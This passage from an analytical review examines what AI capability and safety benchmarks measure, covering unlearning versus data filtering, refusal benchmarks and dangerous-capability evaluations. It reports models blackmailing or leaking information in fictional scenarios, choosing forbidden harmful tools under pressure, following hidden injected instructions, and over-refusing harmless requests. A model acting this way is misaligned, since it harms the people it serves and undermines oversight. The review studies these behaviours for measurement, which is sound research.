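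But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the best of four subjects to train on. Training on mathematics raised results in the other three subjects by up to 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered mathematics results by 4.0 points. These figures are based on provable lower limits on accuracy, not measured accuracies, and the models and data also differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. I doubt that a general ranking of subjects exists.

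One of the clearest cases of broad transfer comes from agent tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. RL on command-line sessions alone raised its scores by 14.2 points in that domain, 11.8 on web search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on calls to external tools. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within ten training steps, and the starting model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so it may partly have been learning what the task was. A control run that rewarded only well-formed answers would help separate these explanations.

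Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on open-ended chat, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an automatic answer checker did much less for open-ended chat. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show this asymmetry.

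### Splitting a fixed budget between size and data

In the earlier comparison of model families, mathematics and commonsense scores were related differently to model size and training data, but families differ in many other ways. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* by training their own models, which had 40 million to 8 billion parameters, at nine levels of compute. At each level, larger models must be trained on less text. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, or one with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion.

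The best split between model size and training data leaned towards larger models for knowledge questions and towards more data for coding. If both scores depended on a single ability, the same split would be best for both. The original training mix contained 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code, which might have explained the difference, so the team varied both shares widely. With equal shares of relevant data, larger models were still better for knowledge. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

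This is good evidence that the two can diverge even when total compute stays the same. However, the team checked the data mix only at the smallest compute level. They also measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, not whether it could write working programs.

### Disabling weights

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which abilities a benchmark requires by removing them one at a time. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall from a passage, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Experts shown a sample of the questions matched them to the intended ability 92% of the time.

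For each ability, the team estimated how much every weight mattered to those questions, set the top 1.024% of weights in certain layers to zero, and ran ten ordinary benchmarks. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

(original score − score after removal) / (original score − score from guessing)

so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks mix several abilities and that similar labels hide different mixtures. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction.

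The published scores for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the removed weights weren't very specific to the abilities they were named after.

| Weights removed | GSM8K score (impact) | NQ-Open score (impact) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Recall from a passage | 73.5% (0.05) | 12.0% (0.33) |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% (0.04) | 13.6% (0.24) |

Removing "quantitative reasoning" hurt performance six times as much on NQ-Open, which contains factual questions, as on GSM8K, which contains mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the two removals differed by about nine questions out of 1,319. Performance on NQ-Open may simply be easy to disrupt, since the model has to produce a short answer that matches the answer key exactly.

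The team repeated the analysis on two other models and reports an average similarity of 0.64 between profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, as evidence that the profiles agree. But two unrelated profiles of ten evenly spread random values would score about 0.77 on that scale. Profiles dominated by one or two abilities would score lower by chance, so 0.64 is little evidence that the profiles agree, though it doesn't prove that they disagree.

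A more convincing test would compare removing the deduction weights with removing equally important weights chosen from a mixture of all ten question sets. The name "deduction" would have some support if removing the deduction weights lowered scores more on a logic benchmark, and less on other benchmarks, than removing the mixed weights did.

### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

The strongest evidence that one ability can be changed separately from others comes from research on biological risks. This research usually uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice benchmark with sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Subject experts wrote the biology questions, which have four options each and cover topics such as virology and viral vectors. They test knowledge that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself, which is why the benchmark is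 called a proxy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered text for others. The stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of words connected with biological threats, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep documents that matched the list but were classified as harmless.

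Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the WMDP biology material, with no apparent net loss on benchmarks outside biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard questions, so the team also used two other tests. One had 868 questions that three other models had failed to answer correctly from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without being shown the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test.

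Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It lowered the standard scores about as well as filtering did, and did better on the multiple-choice version. But the effect quickly wore off when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no special biological material, so the knowledge must still have been there.

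The filtered models didn't recover under the same treatment. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas other researchers have usually undone unlearning within a few hundred steps. A low score right after an intervention can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it, and retraining is a way to tell which.

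Later training can also partly undo filtering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it on such viruses and restored a modest ability in that area. Because Evo 2 models DNA rather than language, this is weak evidence of how fast a language model would regain a filtered ability.

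The method may also work only for facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to push into toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a propensity (what a model tends to do) doesn't depend on exact information and can emerge from many kinds of text, while a scientific fact appears in only a few documents.

### Two kinds of separability

Across ordinary models, WMDP scores rise with general capability, and the four-axis index put the biology questions on the same axis as GPQA. Yet filtering lowered WMDP scores while leaving most general capability intact. These results are compatible because two abilities can rise together across models even if an intervention can change one without much effect on the other.

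Suppose all developers train on similar web text, and a share s of it concerns hazardous biology. A model trained on N tokens then reads sN tokens about hazardous biology. Models with a larger N know more about everything, including hazardous biology, so general knowledge and knowledge of hazardous biology correlate almost perfectly across models. The correlation would be just as high whether s were one in a hundred or one in a million. Filtering changes s, which none of the developers varied, so we can't predict the effect of filtering from their models' scores.

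The correlation could change if many developers began filtering. Some strong models would then do poorly on hazardous biology questions, and a factor analysis of the new models might show a "hazardous biology" factor that wasn't there before.

Conversely, the two benchmarks in the earlier saturation example measured the same ability but correlated only moderately. Nobody could have improved the ability behind one without improving the ability behind the other.

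It is unclear how far the filtering result extends to today's strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. Multiple-choice scores also changed for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When the team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology text, the models' scores often rose, perhaps because the text made them better at guessing.

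The filtered models still answered questions about hazardous information well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking impaired this use of supplied text. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several attacks better than either did alone, but no defence withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Recalling a dangerous fact and using one from a document are therefore also separable abilities, even though both would normally be labelled "biological risk".

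## What safety benchmarks measure

The label "safety" covers a wider mix of tests than "coding" or "mathematics". Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Others test whether it avoids stereotypes, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, or whether it ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. WMDP tests whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge. All these scores could depend on one trait, on several, or mainly on general capability. The answer matters because developers report higher scores as evidence of safer models.

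### Correlations with general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled the scores on each to mean 0 and variance 1. The first principal component captured 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

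| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Not producing harmful content when a prompt tries to get around safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
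| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Answering questions about hazardous topics wrongly | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, tend to correlate with capability, while tests of propensities such as sycophancy may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

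WMDP correlates negatively with capability only because its scores are reversed. Without the reversal, its three sections correlate with capability at 0.81 to 0.88, about as strongly as ETHICS does. Both benchmarks rank models much as a general knowledge test would, but people want models to know the answers to ETHICS and not the answers to WMDP. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as normative for this reason. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

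A low correlation with the capability score is harder to interpret than a high one. MATH, one of the 12 capability benchmarks, correlated with the score at only about 0.62, well below ETHICS, but this is not a good reason to think that MATH measures something other than capability. A safety benchmark with a low correlation might measure a separate safety trait, a specialized skill or mostly noise.

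The weaker correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, an observed correlation of −0.28 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.1. The real uncertainty is larger, since eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

### One name, different results

BBQ, the set of questions that invite stereotypes, has two halves. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the right response is to say so. For example, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old might both ask a colleague for help, and the question is which of them couldn't use the computer. In the disambiguated half, the text gives the answer.

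Scores on the disambiguated half of BBQ correlate with capability at 0.77, and scores on the ambiguous half at −0.37. The disambiguated half is close to a reading test, and BBQ's designers included it for comparison. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety result. The correlation for the ambiguous half depends on which models are tested. Among 27 base models, which have had no chat training, it was 0.31.

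For TruthfulQA, the correlation depends on how researchers score the answers. It is 0.81 when models choose from a list, but 0.33 when they write their own answers and GPT-4o judges only whether these are true. It rises to 0.73 when the answers must also be informative. A reply of "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model can improve its truth score by saying little.

Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, provides an example where the mathematics explains the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a model that always states the same confidence, it equals

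(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time and always states 99%. It is overconfident but scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098, which looks much better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, after they reversed the scores so that higher was better. A measure based on the first term alone correlated at only 0.20.

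Agent benchmarks, in which models act through tools or judge such actions, have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four such benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each was unsafe. They are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" flags every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its flags are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. This gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

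Models' F1 scores on R-Judge correlated with their MMLU scores at 0.76, but their specificity, the share of safe records they correctly call safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on which metric an analyst computes from the same answers.

### Properties that improve with capability

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. If a model recommends fewer wrong doses of a medicine, patients are safer whether the improvement came from safety research or more training data. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue mainly that researchers should work on problems that won't shrink as models get stronger. Falsehoods still matter, but the correlation of 0.81 for TruthfulQA is a reason to compare models of similar capability before crediting a better score to a new safety method.

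The forecast that such problems will shrink is less well supported than the correlations. Developers with the most compute may also do the most safety training, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Safety and capability scores would then rise together even if capability alone did not improve safety.

The correlations can also change depending on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into a capability score and compared it with success at simulated retail tasks and with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. In those scenarios, Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at the retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

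The correlation was −0.44 across the first 21 models and shrank to −0.16 after Wang and colleagues added 19 more. Among the new models alone, it was 0.07. Chance could produce a change this large, so it isn't evidence that newer models behave differently. But someone who saw only the first 21 models might have concluded that capability makes models more dangerous.

Among models from the same developer, capability was also only weakly correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks, at −0.14 on average. After the team adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on this test, and for more than half on a test of jailbreak resistance. These shares are rough because there were only a few models from each developer, but they are evidence that training choices affect these scores in ways that a general knowledge test doesn't capture.

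*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU was higher (correlation −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model was not noticeably easier to attack in the languages where its knowledge was unusually weak. Subtracting the averages removes overall differences between models, so the adjusted correlation doesn't show whether stronger models are safer in general.

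### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Safety scores might share a trait of their own, distinct from capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* looked for such a trait using only safety benchmarks. The study collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. It fitted the two-parameter IRT formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model one ability estimate per benchmark. It then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores and allowed the factors to correlate.

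A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly (RMSEA 0.32). A two-factor model explained 69% (CFI 0.88), and a three-factor model explained 77% (CFI 0.97). One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. The researchers use the three-factor model but conclude firmly only that there are at least two factors, which seems right.

The table combines their factors with the details they list for each benchmark.

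| Factor | Benchmark | Listed as testing | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harm refusal | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language-model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Trained similarity metric |
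| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

The five benchmarks listed under "harm refusal" are spread over all three factors, so that label doesn't correspond to just one factor. The refusal strictness factor correlates at 0.65 with the contextual harm factor and at 0.01 with the truthfulness factor.

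OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Scores on it correlate negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The invented figures below separate two possible causes of a high HarmBench score.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
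|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 60% |
| Lenient | 70% | 20% |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% |

The strict and lenient models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, by the standard measure from signal detection theory, but the strict model has a lower threshold for refusing. The discerning model is better at telling the requests apart. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores move in opposite directions, whereas they would rise together if models differed mainly in discernment. A high position on this factor therefore mostly indicates a lower threshold for refusing. Calling that an ability would be misleading, as would calling the strict model safer without considering the harmless requests it refuses.

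An average over all eight benchmarks hides this trade-off. The eight sets of ability estimates have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.10. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and one penalizes refusing harmless ones, so a developer could probably raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

The three factors coincide with the scoring methods in the last column of the table. All four benchmarks on the first factor use a language model as judge, both on the second use a trained metric or classifier, and both on the third use string matching. Method variance could also produce this pattern if models differed in some feature of their writing that each kind of scorer treated differently. For example, string matching usually looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and may miss a refusal in unusual words.

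The match between the factors and the scoring methods could be a coincidence. If the eight benchmarks were split at random into groups of four, two and two, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 210. That figure overstates the evidence, because the decision to put a classifier and a similarity metric in one category came after the factors were known. The pairing of the two string-matched benchmarks doesn't depend on that decision, and it would happen by chance about 1 time in 14.

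The paper describes judges as imperfect and the factor names as summaries that need further validation, but it does not test whether the factors correspond to the scoring methods. Benchmark content explains some of the results well. Model strictness is a simple explanation for the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, and a judge's errors would have to differ greatly between models to produce correlations of that size. Content explains the other two factors less well. It isn't obvious why refusing harmful requests on Do-Not-Answer should correlate with avoiding misconceptions on TruthfulQA, or why AdvBench should be separate from the other refusal benchmarks.

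The researchers could check this without rerunning any model by scoring all the stored answers to the refusal benchmarks with one judge and repeating the factor analysis. If AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer moved to the same factor as HarmBench, the scoring method would explain much of the current factor structure.

### Inside a single refusal benchmark

A narrower label might still match a single attribute. Stewart and colleagues tested this for "harmful refusal", the tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests. They used data from HELM Safety, a public suite with four datasets that could plausibly measure it. Models passed 92% to 94% of the items on three of these, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, models passed 67%, and the team analyzed 81 models' answers to 398 items.

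HarmBench's items include 199 direct requests, 99 requests within a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The items also fall into seven harm domains, such as cybercrime and misinformation. Stewart and colleagues compared structures by how well they predicted held-out answers, using log-loss. This is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a structure gave to the observed outcome, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

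| Structure | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dimension | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three request types | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm domains | 0.255 | 77% |

The best one-dimensional model, which had a log-loss of 0.322, includes a floor on the pass rate, like the floor for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. Without the floor, the log-loss was 0.470. A simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination reached 0.330, so the software probably had trouble fitting the more flexible one. That makes 0.322 the fairer comparison, and using 0.470 instead would make the case against one dimension look much stronger.

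Separating three request types gave better predictions than using a single dimension in all five random splits of the data. Adding the seven domains barely improved the predictions, so the useful distinctions are mostly between types of request rather than between subjects such as chemistry and cybercrime.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation between the factors. The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlates at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's copyright score depends mainly on what it memorized. A model that never memorized a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes the item without refusing.

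The team then removed the copyright items and compared one dimension with separate factors for direct and contextual requests. The log-loss was 0.293 for one dimension and 0.278 for two. Two factors had the lower loss in every split, but the gap was only 0.015, compared with 0.064 in the full set. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the single dimension had no floor in the second test. Even so, direct and contextual requests seem to measure closely related tendencies, and a single score for both would lose far less information than the full HarmBench average does.

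Combining different attributes can also make comparisons between developers misleading. Suppose company A's models pass 90% of the 300 ordinary requests and 50% of 100 copyright requests, while company B's pass 80% of both. Each company's models pass 320 of 400 items, so a combined score would suggest equal refusal ability, even though company B's models score 30 percentage points higher on the copyright requests and company A's score 10 points higher on the ordinary ones.

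Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on refusal ability and compared them item by item, as Zeinfeld and colleagues did with students and chatbots. Thirteen items differed between the two groups when they used a single score for all of HarmBench, but only one did when they used separate scores for the three request types.

The drop from 13 to 1 overstates how fully the problem is solved. Those counts use a cutoff strict enough to make even one false alarm across all items unlikely. With a looser cutoff for each item, the count fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. Matching on separate scores may also hide some real differences, because the scores come from the same items being tested. The results are consistent with the combined score having created many of the apparent differences, but OpenAI and Anthropic models may still differ on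 some items.

### Ability, knowledge and propensity

Many safety scores combine what a model tends to do with what it can do. When a benchmark counts harmful results, the rate is

harmful results = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed

A weak model that attempts 80% of harmful requests and succeeds at 20% of those produces harmful results 16% of the time. A strong model that attempts 20% and succeeds at 80% of those produces them equally often. Both get the same score on a safety benchmark that measures how often models produce harmful results, but only the weak model would become much more dangerous if its abilities improved.

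Ren and colleagues' HarmBench figures probably contain this mixture. The researchers measured how often attacks failed and correlated that rate with capability, separately for base models and chat models.

| HarmBench test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | −0.79 | −0.43 |
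| Jailbreaks from an optimized string of text | −0.62 | −0.28 |

Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so differences in their safety scores should mostly reflect how well they can produce the harmful text. A weak base model that rambles is scored as safer. Chat training adds differences in willingness to refuse, which need not correlate with capability, and the correlations among chat models are much closer to zero. This explanation fits all four rows, though base and chat models also differ in other ways.

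AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, also counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks. The table compares its results with those of three other models; higher scores are safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent (resisting hidden instructions) | AgentHarm |
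|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost every safe record unsafe and often followed hidden instructions, so its AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence at the tasks. But incompetence can't explain the whole ranking, because the published AgentHarm scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with GPQA across the 18 models.

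AgentHarm also provides some of the best evidence for a real trait. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. AgentHarm involves tools and several steps, while StrongREJECT involves a single prompt, so format is unlikely to explain the correlation. Both use OpenAI models as graders, but the result held with a different grader. InjecAgent and R-Judge specificity had no clear relationship with StrongREJECT (0.21 and −0.11). The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the AgentHarm correlation is 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarity among models from the same developer. Still, willingness to comply with harmful requests seems to carry over between quite different tests, and it seems distinct from resisting hidden instructions or recognizing danger in a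 record.

Another approach is to design the test so that differences in ability don't affect the result. In each scenario, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent two tools that could complete the task, one safe and one harmful, and told it that both achieved the same goal. The instructions warned against the harmful tool. Calls to the safe tool returned error messages, and the researchers added pressures such as deadlines or a lack of resources. Because the harmful tool was simulated, a model needed no real skill in biology or hacking to choose it.

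Sehwag and colleagues measured how readily models choose harmful tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure. They report that this propensity was largely unrelated to general capability. But their design assumes that every model can use the tools competently, so a model that often makes faulty calls might still look safe.

The propensity also depended heavily on the tools' names. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless ones, although the tools did the same thing and came with the same warnings about their consequences. A benchmark that used only alarming names would have measured o4-mini's response to those names and poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere.

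Tests of knowledge have the opposite weakness, because their scores may be unrelated to how an agent acts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on several independently built benchmarks, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Wang and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm across 18 models. The correlation in their first seven models was −0.64, which suggested a strong trade-off, but this disappeared in the larger sample.

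The label can even reverse the meaning of "ability". Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks and called the result a model's "latent safety ability" in each case. A model raises this number by refusing on HarmBench and by answering incorrectly on the biology section of WMDP, so a model that knows no biology would rank among the safest on that section. The formula works equally well in both cases because it only requires that one kind of answer count as a pass. Spagliardi and colleagues note that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than a single competence.

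Safety benchmarks measure several different traits, only some of which closely follow general capability. Tests of what a model knows, such as ETHICS and WMDP, do follow it closely, so training a stronger model can by itself improve or worsen the score. Propensities have a weaker and less stable relationship with capability, and they don't all rise and fall together. Compliance with harmful requests is the strongest candidate for a distinct trait, but the evidence so far suggests that it reflects a model's threshold for refusing more than its skill at recognizing harm.

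## Designing dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. The result depends on the user as well as the model, since advice that helps a biology student may not help a virologist.

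The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
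- A threat simulation runs a large part of an attack scenario with harmless materials, for instance by giving novices the same task with and without a model.

Simulations give the most direct evidence, but they cost too much to run for every model.

### Meta's tests of a coding model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with 32 billion parameters, relative to three open models that anyone could already download. Meta wanted to release CWM's weights. The biological and chemical tests cover two kinds of task.

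| | Public | Private, dual-use | Private, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | LitQA, WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
| Experimental design | BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA, SeqQA | None | Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

Private questions are less likely to end up in training data. Meta's own two tests ask about organisms that resemble dangerous ones but could do less harm. For the BioProtocol test, experts chose 15 such organisms and wrote 60 full laboratory protocols, which supplied 400 multiple-choice questions.

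For cyber risk, Meta used WMDP's cyber questions and three sets of practical challenges. One set, Cybench, has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The other two were 10 practice machines from the training site Hack The Box and 12 private challenges on attacking compiled programs. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and Meta counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Meta did not test the models' ability to do AI research.

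Meta concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of the other open models, and released it. That is a reasonable conclusion about added risk, because on each test below, at least one other model scored higher than CWM. But the order of the models changes from test to test.

| Test (score in %) | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
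| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in protocols) | 17.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 63.6 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 61.4 |
| Cybench | 25.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Hack The Box (intermediate steps) | 41.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 41.9 |

CWM was 5 points behind Qwen3-Coder on WMDP biology and 5 points ahead on BioLP-Bench. Both gaps are about three standard errors, so noise is unlikely to explain them. The cause could be a difference in skill or in format. WMDP is multiple-choice, while BioLP-Bench requires written answers that another model grades.

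The cyber results are harder to interpret. Maverick came first on WMDP cyber and last on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b did the opposite. A gap between knowledge and practice doesn't easily explain this, because Maverick also came first on Hack The Box, which is practical. The Cybench difference is only 11 solved challenges against 7, or about one standard error. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attacking the system, so its practical scores may understate its skill.

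### Domains as risk labels

"Biological" and "cyber" name kinds of harm. Developers identify these through threat modelling, in which experts work out how a severe harm could happen. For example, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, which includes AI research; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft chose them for the damage they could do, and a government needs to know about pandemic risk whether or not "biology" is a single ability. But if it isn't, a low score on one biology test is weak evidence about biological skills that the test leaves out.

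Evaluations can also miss risks outside the chosen domains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Most focused on predefined categories and scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Some abilities, such as programming, matter in several domains. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks related to biological risk: designing DNA fragments that fit together, disguising fragments from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments. The robot task is largely programming. The biologists who attempted the tasks for comparison lost marks for both programming and biological mistakes.

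A single domain can also contain skills that improve separately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at exploiting weaknesses, but no clear evidence that it was much better at finding them.

The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May, but spending on the search for them had also risen sharply. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. Earlier tools had probably already found most of curl's vulnerabilities.

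### How closely the risks follow general capability

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides some of the most direct evidence by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time. The table summarizes the comparison.

| Area | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Comparable on many, ahead on some |
| AI research | Comparable |
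| Automated chemical and biological tests | Comparable, slightly ahead on some |
| Exploiting software weaknesses | Substantially behind |

Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes its cyber skill to general capability. General capability can explain why Opus 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8, but not why it was so far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting weaknesses when the two were close on most other tests. Mythos 5 may be somewhat stronger overall, but a small overall difference would probably not produce a large gap in one skill.

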